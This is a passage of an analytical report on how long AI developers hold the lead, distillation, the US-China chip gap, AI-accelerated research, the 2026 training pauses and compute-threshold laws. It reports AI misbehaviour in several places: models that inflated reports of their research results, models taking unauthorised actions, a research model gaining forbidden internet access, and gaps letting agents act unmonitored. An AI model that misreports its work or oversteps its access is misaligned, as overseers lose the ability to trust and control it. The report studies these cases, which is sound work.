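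At the frontier, growth in compute contributes far more than these gains. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best in the last, GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 on the equation's scale. GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the compute, which adds 2.9. Shared progress adds 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta adds 0.3, but GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than other OpenAI models, which subtracts 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

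The conclusion about access is reasonable, but 80–90% is probably too high. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times as much compute adds only 0.47. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for about two-thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and the shared gain is about 50-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

The compute figures for the biggest closed models are also guesses by outsiders. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those models and still found that compute mattered most. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, and they calculate its compute from all 671 billion of its parameters, although only 37 billion are active for any one token. Counting only the active parameters would cut its compute from about 71 times Llama 2's to about 4 times, and compute would then explain only about a quarter of the improvement.

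The study also leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the data do not cover the compute they use while answering. This omission matters a great deal for leads. Reasoning put OpenAI's o1-mini well ahead in September 2024, while GPT-4.5, the study's top model, never led the ECI.

The 61-fold figure for "secret sauce" is little help in judging who can stay in first place. Microsoft and Nvidia reached it largely with small models, some of which were trained with the help of larger ones. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training the result on the larger model's outputs. The equation leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. The developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study offers no good evidence that any of the three had a lasting technical advantage.

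Compute alone does not produce a lead either. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, but its best released model was well behind the leader in July 2026. Some of that capacity may go to customers or future models, so xAI could still use it to improve its ranking.

### What lets rivals catch up

Ideas spread quickly once a rival knows that they work. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview, but DeepSeek soon had a comparable model and published its training method. Mertens and colleagues attribute a 7.5-fold gain to shared progress, which roughly measures the value of this spread. All of that gain came between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024. The study found no further gain in the third period, perhaps because it excludes reasoning models.

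People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the following April its Muse Spark model brought the company much closer to the frontier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from the new staff.

**Distillation** is a more direct way to copy. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer's model can learn the intermediate steps too. The developer gets worked examples without discovering a method that produces them.

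Training on a stronger model's answers can improve a fairly small model far more than reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. When DeepSeek released R1, it reported training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways. The model scored 47% on a set of competition mathematics problems after reinforcement learning and 73% after training on R1's answers.

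Companies also try to distill their rivals' models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's figures measure the scale of the alleged effort, but not how much it improved the companies' models. Distillation can't explain everything about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which launched 37 days after Claude Fable 5. That left little time to collect answers from Fable 5 and train on them.

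Developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. DeepSeek still produced R1 about four months later, so hiding the reasoning cannot have protected that lead for long. Keeping a model private is much more effective because rivals cannot collect its answers.

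Theft of a leading model's weights would erase its developer's lead overnight, because the thief could run the model or train it further, given enough chips. Weights can also spread quickly. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. But stolen weights would not include the training data or code, so the thief would fall behind again when the developer finished its next model.

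Rivals can also buy the same hardware. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large American developer, and cloud companies rent them out, so a company with enough money can usually close a compute gap with a domestic rival. This is harder for Chinese developers.

### The chip gap between the US and China

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings probably held.

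Horinger's estimated capacity was about 81,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip), or about 7% of Colossus 2's. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to Colossus 2 in size.

China's shortage of computing power comes from a lack of chips rather than data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put China's total data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the US. The gap in chips is much larger. Huawei will make only a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate a roughly 25-fold difference in total computing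 power and expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is one of the main limits on Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Switching to Huawei's chips also takes time, and according to SemiAnalysis, the switch delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models.

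Chinese models can be only months behind while Huawei is years behind partly because Chinese developers also own Nvidia chips and can rent more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that the US sets no limit on how much computing power a Chinese customer can rent remotely, and that cloud companies do not publish the totals. Imports could matter even more. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

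Following also takes less compute than leading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, needed far less compute than GPT-5 to reach about the same score eight months later. Going by the equation above, a developer with a fourteenth of its rival's compute and equally good techniques should score about 70% when the rival scores 85%. If it waits for better techniques to spread, it can make up much of the difference. A shortage of chips therefore does more to stop Chinese companies from taking first place, which none has taken, than to stop them from staying close.

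### Secrets, data and money

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how seriously one developer takes secrecy. Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal data, but removed from the published version most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things that would help its rivals, though the redactions keep outsiders from judging how much that knowledge would help.

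The value of private data is just as hard to judge. A company with many customers can see where its models fail at real work and train the next model on similar tasks. This may be one reason open-weight models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. But OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic throughout 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic still caught up, so user data can't be decisive by themselves.

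A lead also brings in money for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of the estimate. This revenue growth probably helps the leading companies stay ahead of smaller developers. It does less to separate Anthropic from OpenAI, because both have enough revenue to keep buying chips. Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their other businesses.

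### Will AI that does AI research widen leads?

Many people expect that using AI to do AI research will make leads permanent. The developer with the best model can use it to do research faster, which produces a better model, which speeds up research again. A rival that starts slightly behind would then fall further and further behind.

A simple example shows that the argument is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that developer A scores 160 on the ECI and developer B is six months behind. Each improves by 14 points a year until it reaches 174. Its models are then useful enough to double its pace to 28 points a year, and at 188 its pace doubles again to 56.

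| Month | A's score | B's score | Score gap | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 174 | 167 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 188 | 174 | 14 points | 6 months |
| 21 | 202 | 181 | 21 points | 6 months |

Faster progress triples the score gap, so a six-month lead matters more, but B is never more than six months behind because its own models give it the same boost when they reach the same level. For the lag to grow, A needs something B will still lack when it reaches A's present level, such as more chips or better research ideas. If A sells its best model, B can use it for research straight away and may catch up sooner.

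A wider score gap could still be dangerous, since with a 21-point lead A may have abilities that B cannot defend against. If A used them to hold B back, the lag would grow beyond six months.

Chips matter here because researchers need them to test ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the pace of research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

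research pace = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, ten times as much research labour makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. A developer with AI researchers as good as its rival's but a fourteenth of the chips would work at roughly a quarter of the rival's pace. In practice it would be even slower, because running the AI researchers also takes chips. Automated research is therefore most likely to produce a lasting lead where the gap in computing power is already large, as it is between the US and China.

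The limits could be tighter than Cotra's formula implies. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where one part of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on coding and the rest cannot go faster, even instant, free coding would at most double their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and people can move some of their time to the work that AI cannot yet do.

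There is already good evidence of a speed-up at one company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

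Cotra calculates that AI must be multiplying Anthropic's research labour by much more than two for the company's overall pace to double. Chips supply part of the progress, so research has to go perhaps two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times the labour under the formula. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelve times, which is consistent with that estimate, although people often misjudge their own productivity.

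The speed-up surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is still uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic's benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined tasks, on which models have improved fastest.

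AI is much less impressive when it has to do a whole research project by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous count, but its method also slowed training. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%, and most of the gain seems to have come from older methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then wrote reports that made the work look more original and successful than it was, so a company using them would have had to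 check everything.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training and still could not match it. This suggests that carrying out ideas, as well as coming up with them, was a bottleneck. But this was one task, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

METR's tests of public models in November, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that required judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

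These results are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. AI can write code and run experiments much faster than people, but people still choose which experiments are worth running. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

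So far, the speed-up has not given Anthropic a lasting lead. Faster research may well have helped it overtake OpenAI in June 2026. But by November, after Anthropic had spent a year progressing at perhaps twice its old pace, the two companies were level on the ECI.

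## Can the leader afford to pause alone?

With leads as short as recent ones, the top developer can pause alone for a few weeks and stay ahead, but not for half a year. A unilateral pause is a halt or delay in training or release that one developer makes without any promise from its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI each made two in the second half of 2026, and by November neither had visibly lost ground to the other. Because both had paused, we can't tell from comparing them how much ground a company loses if it pauses while its rival keeps going.

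### A race for a single prize

The best-known model of the problem is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every useful precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

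Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most about s − Δ to it. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the follower. Cutting corners is therefore the better choice for the follower when

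s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

Above Δ/e, the leader tempts the follower to overtake. Its safest stable choice is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Suppose taking every precaution would delay a team by a year. A three-month lead is then a Δ of 0.25.

| Lead | Leader's safety and chance of disaster, e = 1 | Leader's safety and chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
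| Seven weeks | 0.13, 87% | 0.27, 73% |
| Three months | 0.25, 75% | 0.50, 50% |
| Nine months | 0.75, 25% | 1, 0% |

The percentages depend on the invented figure of a year, so they are not forecasts, but the pattern carries over to the real world. When enmity is at its highest, the leader spends exactly as much time on safety as it has in lead. At half that enmity, a leader with a three-month lead can spend six months on safety, because the follower would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly.

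Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. That comparison is too pessimistic for a leader with a big margin, because in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model such a leader chooses full safety even without promises from its rivals. The comparison fits two nearly level companies much better.

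Surprisingly, the danger in the model also rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind knows it can win by giving up a little caution. This supports the worry that publishing the exact gap between companies would encourage a rival to hurry.

### A race with many rounds

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020), a later model, changes the result by dividing the race into many rounds. Teams earn something in every round, and the first to finish gets a large prize. A team that skips precautions saves money and moves faster, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Careless teams win if the finish is close, but in a longer race the income from each round matters more, and skipping precautions is the better strategy only when a setback is unlikely.

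For example, suppose that precautions cost a team 10% of its income and that skipping them brings a 20% chance of losing everything. Leaving the final prize aside, a careful team keeps 90% of its income on average, and a careless one keeps 80%. Even a team with no lead would then do better by taking precautions.

The AI industry has so far looked more like this second kind of race. Companies have lost first place and regained it, and accidents have delayed them. OpenAI's August halt, for instance, followed its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. But if AI that does AI research soon gives one company a decisive advantage, the industry will be in the first kind of race, where a lead of a few weeks provides very little safety.

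### Plans for different amounts of time

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts safety plans by how much time they assume is available for safety work. Plan A assumes about ten years, which would take a strong international agreement. Plan B assumes one to three years, with the US government treating the lead of American companies as a national security priority. In Plan C, the leading company acts largely alone and spends most of its lead on safety, which gives it one to nine months, probably towards the lower end. Plan D is for a company that won't spend its lead on safety, where the outcome depends almost entirely on a handful of concerned employees.

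Greenblatt guesses that the risk of AI taking control is about 20% in the situation for Plan C and 45% in the one for Plan D. These are one person's judgments, but they show why a few months might matter. A unilateral pause falls under Plan C, where Greenblatt measures the lead over companies that would spend less on safety. Those companies may be further behind than the nearest rival.

### The arithmetic of a pause

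The lead that remains after a pause is

lead after = lead before − delay to the leader's next model + slowing of rivals

The middle term can be shorter than the pause because some work continues. The last term is there because rivals who copy the leader have less to copy when it slows down. The next table gives the remaining lead in weeks. A minus sign means the former leader is that many weeks behind.

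| Pause | Lead of 7 weeks | Lead of 3 months (13 weeks) | Lead of 9 months (39 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, all of it delays the next model | 1 | 7 | 33 |
| 6 weeks, half of it delays the next model | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| 6 weeks, all of it delays the next model, rivals slow by 2 weeks | 3 | 9 | 35 |
| 26 weeks, all of it delays the next model | −19 | −13 | 13 |
| 26 weeks, all of it delays the next model, rivals slow by 9 weeks | −10 | −4 | 22 |

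A six-week pause uses up nearly all of a seven-week lead, about half of a three-month lead and less than a sixth of a nine-month lead. Of these three, only a nine-month lead is long enough for the leader to pause for six months and stay ahead, even if rivals depend on the leader for a third of their progress.

A pause by the leader cannot delay rivals by more than it delays the leader, unless they also choose to pause. A rival that only copied the leader would be delayed by the full amount and never catch up. Some copying certainly happens, as OpenAI acknowledges in a cybersecurity plan, but OpenAI and Anthropic have overtaken each other with their own research, so neither depends wholly on the other.

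A company that delays training usually keeps selling its current models, and rivals can go on learning from those. The delay would affect rivals only later, when they had to wait longer to learn from the leader's next model. By contrast, *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause, and that other developers should be told and should pause related work too. If everyone complied, rivals would slow by about as much as the leader, whose lead would hardly change.

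The lead before the pause is the least certain number in the formula. GPT-5.5 Pro appeared to be five months ahead but lost its lead after 47 days, so a company that relied on that estimate and paused for three months would have fallen behind about halfway through. Planning around how long past leaders stayed in first place is safer than planning around the current score gap.

### The pauses of 2026

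In June, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was offering to stop by itself. Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI said democratic governments should set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within three months, each had halted some training on its own.

OpenAI disclosed its first halt on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened the security of its research systems and monitored more of its models' activity. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

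The halt was partial. Smaller training runs continued, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work did too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August and that it had delayed parts of the Astra model's development and release. GPT-6 Astra still came out in early September.

Some of the leader's disadvantage would continue after a halt ended, because safety monitoring takes computing power that a rival without such monitoring could use for other work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If monitoring covered half of a company's computing and the total stayed fixed, about 9% of that total would go to monitoring.

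Anthropic's first halt became public around the same time. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

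OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The company resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes this halt as having a real competitive cost but gives no figure.

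Anthropic's second pause is the longest with a stated length, and the only one of the four that did not follow an incident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

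Amodei's description of the race fits the record. If a six-week delay in pretraining delayed release by six weeks, it would use up nearly all of the seven weeks that the typical leading model stays on top. Anthropic had no lead in November, when it was level with OpenAI, so by the formula above, a six-week release delay would have put it six weeks behind.

OpenAI's two halts totaled 25 days. At its long-run pace of 14 points a year, the frontier gains about one point on the index in that time. OpenAI and Anthropic were level in both September and November, so the halts did not put OpenAI clearly behind. The halts may have had little effect, or Anthropic's own summer pause may have offset them.

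### Does a delay slow anything down?

Critics suspect that a company loses little from a delay like Anthropic's because it can put its computing power to other uses. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for their later training. If so, the delay would be a normal part of the development cycle.

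The chips have many other uses. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because it lacked computing power for them. A company with such a shortage can earn revenue from idle training chips at once, if they are suited to serving subscribers.

A company that waits can also train faster later. If the number of chips available for a training run grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing does, the company will have about 17% more after six weeks. A run that would have taken 12 weeks then takes a little over ten, so starting six weeks late means finishing about four weeks late. Better methods discovered in the meantime could shorten the delay further.

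In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its own model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. The group expects a separate 14-day waiting rule, which Anthropic announced in the same essay as the delay, to slow progress more if the company keeps to it throughout.

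Lifland's estimate concerns dangerous capabilities, which may depend much more on continued research than on when one pretraining run starts. It does not mean that Anthropic's next model will be only two or three days late. A model could come out several weeks late, and its developer could lose first place for a while, even if the delay hardly changed the long-run pace.

If Lifland is right, the pause would do little harm to Anthropic's position but would also do little to slow AI down. Its value for safety then depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Using the time before training begins to make the model's weights harder to steal would be useful even if the wait itself achieved nothing.

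OpenAI's halts are harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning comes late in training, so stopping it affects models that are close to release. OpenAI also kept many research tasks on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Using the same chips to serve customers does not by itself make up for that loss.

### Can outsiders check?

Outsiders cannot see when a company starts pretraining or know when it had planned to start. Anthropic disclosed its delay after it had begun, so nobody outside could compare the original schedule with the new one. Rivals have the same problem, so a company willing to slow down if its competitor did would have to trust the competitor's claim that it had.

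Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Verification is difficult even when a company invites outsiders in. According to BNN Bloomberg, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

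Some readers of StanislavKrym's post reply that a fake pause would be foolish. Employees would know, and someone would probably tell the press. Anthropic would lose much of the trust it has built, just to gain a few weeks of training. This is a fair argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker against a partial truth, such as describing a convenient gap between two training runs as a sacrifice, because few employees would see that as misconduct.

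Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, may soon provide a better check. Anthropic has begun working with them. They could record the planned date of a training run in advance, see what the chips were used for during the delay and report when the run began. They would have to be free to publish their findings, and METR was not entirely free to do so when it reviewed Anthropic in the autumn.

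A company can benefit from its own pause without proving to outsiders that it paused. If six weeks of security work makes its model harder to steal, the work helps whether or not anyone believes that training stopped. Proof matters when the company wants to persuade rivals to slow down too.

### The less careful rival

The most serious objection to stopping alone is that the lead may pass to a developer that takes more risks. RogerDearnaley, one of StanislavKrym's readers, gives a hypothetical example in which things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful developer moves quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, because the other developers would continue.

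The same numbers give a different answer for a short pause. Suppose the careful developer is sure to finish first if it doesn't pause, and call the chance that a pause costs it the lead q. The pause must then raise the developer's own 80% by more than

20 percentage points × q / (1 − q)

If the chance of losing the lead (q) is 10%, the safety work has to reduce the risk by only 2.2 points to be worthwhile. At 25%, it has to reduce the risk by 6.7 points, and at 50% by 20 points, which would mean eliminating it. A company that stops for good is certain to lose the lead, so on these assumptions no amount of safety work can justify stopping. The objection is therefore strong against an indefinite stop, but much weaker when a company with a comfortable lead delays for a few weeks.

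Amodei takes much the same position in his essay. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also reports a six-week delay, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The calculation assumes that the leader is more careful than the follower, and every leader has an incentive to believe this about itself. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in 2026. If the follower is just as careful, the 20-point penalty disappears and any benefit is enough to justify a pause.

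Whether the leader can pause alone also depends on how careful its nearest rival is. When Anthropic delayed its pretraining, its nearest rival was OpenAI, which had halted training twice in four months. If OpenAI counts as a careful developer, Anthropic's lead over less careful ones was probably several months, since the best open-weight model was about three months behind and Google, Meta and xAI had been further back in July. Otherwise, Anthropic had no lead to use for a pause.

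A related argument is that a careful company must stay in front to influence the others. Amodei writes that good practices spread more strongly from the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He concedes in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still set an example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if Anthropic can encourage better practices from second place, and its lead makes everyone else go faster, then losing first place for a few weeks hurts safety less than it hurts Anthropic's business.

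Even the commercial damage may be small, since few business customers change their model provider in any one year. Sam Altman accepted in September that focusing more on safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. This is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the company had been listed for only 11 days and its price could have risen for other reasons.

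### Delays for ordinary reasons

Companies have often gone months without a better model for reasons that had little to do with safety, and those gaps show how far behind a company can fall during a long delay. Google began 2026 close to the frontier but released no large model between February and the end of July. Its lag grew by 6.9 months in the first seven months of the year, almost as much as if it had released nothing.

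Meta announced the Llama 4 family in April 2025 but postponed its largest model, Behemoth. A year later, Meta was nearly 19 months behind, though Muse Spark then closed much of the gap. Elon Musk promised xAI's Grok 5 for the end of 2025, then moved it to early 2026. xAI's lag more than doubled during 2025.

These cases probably overstate how far a deliberate pause would set a company back. A company often postpones a model because it is disappointing, and would have fallen behind even if it had released the model on time. Anthropic, by contrast, is delaying while it is near the top. All three gaps were also much longer than six weeks. This fits the arithmetic above, which shows that a delay of five months or more is enough to take a company from first place to well behind the leaders.

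Governments have also imposed delays. US export controls made Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and officials required OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Epoch AI's record still shows Anthropic in first place continuously from 9 June to 1 September, because it counts a model from its release, whether or not customers can still use it. A halt in sales could therefore cost a company revenue without affecting its rank.

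### Evidence that would settle the question

Anthropic's delay will not affect the rankings for some time. If pretraining begins in January 2027 and takes three months, and later training and testing take another three to seven, the model would come out between July and November. Any models Anthropic releases before then will probably build on pretraining it has already done, so if it falls behind in spring 2027, the delay is unlikely to be the cause.

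When the model appears, its rank alone will be little evidence of the effect of a delay, since a fraction of a point can decide first place. Losing six weeks means losing 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 14 points a year, or about 3.2 at the faster pace of June to November 2026. The margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score in September was about three points either way, so a single comparison between two models could easily miss a real effect or suggest a false one.

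A more convincing sign would be a gap of more than three points that opened when the delayed model was due and lasted through several releases by both companies. The gap would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had not paused in the meantime. If Anthropic stayed level while OpenAI trained without interruption, that would suggest that a developer can make up six weeks of lost pretraining.

Internal records would be better evidence than scores. The most useful would be the planned and actual start dates of pretraining, the day staff first used the finished model, and how much computing went to other research during the delay. With the same dates from OpenAI, evaluators could compare how long each stage took with and without a halt. Sales figures from before and after the delayed release would show whether customers noticed the wait.

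## How does a short lead affect oversight based on computing power?

Laws in Europe and the United States identify the most advanced AI models by their training compute. When leads are as short as they have been recently, governments can use these laws to learn of a new danger roughly half a year before it spreads, but they cannot use them to stop it from spreading. By Epoch AI's estimates, two Chinese open-weight models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 within nine months of its release, and both were trained with less compute than the threshold for the EU's strictest rules.

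### Why regulators use training compute

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that such thresholds are the best first filter. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins from the planned model size and amount of data, so a law can require precautions, such as protection against theft, during training. Test scores come too late for that because they require a model to test.

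Large training runs also need a lot of hardware. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 4,000 of them for three months, even at full speed. Cloud companies that rent out chips can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, so most universities and small companies fall below the thresholds.

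Compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually makes it more capable and so able to do more harm, but there are exceptions at each step. Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold to be used only to pick which models get a closer look. The safeguards each model needs would then be chosen based on tests of the model itself.

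### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite crossing the threshold.

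The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. The Commission says a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But it gave further work on the systemic-risk criteria a low priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

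American state laws set thresholds ten times higher than the EU's. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Unlike the European Commission, California officials cannot designate a model below the threshold for coverage. They can recommend a new definition of the models covered, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

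### Three similar models on different sides of the EU threshold

The table shows Epoch AI's June 2026 scores and compute estimates for GPT-5, the two Chinese models that roughly matched it, and xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Released | ECI (90% interval) | Estimated training compute | Epoch's confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
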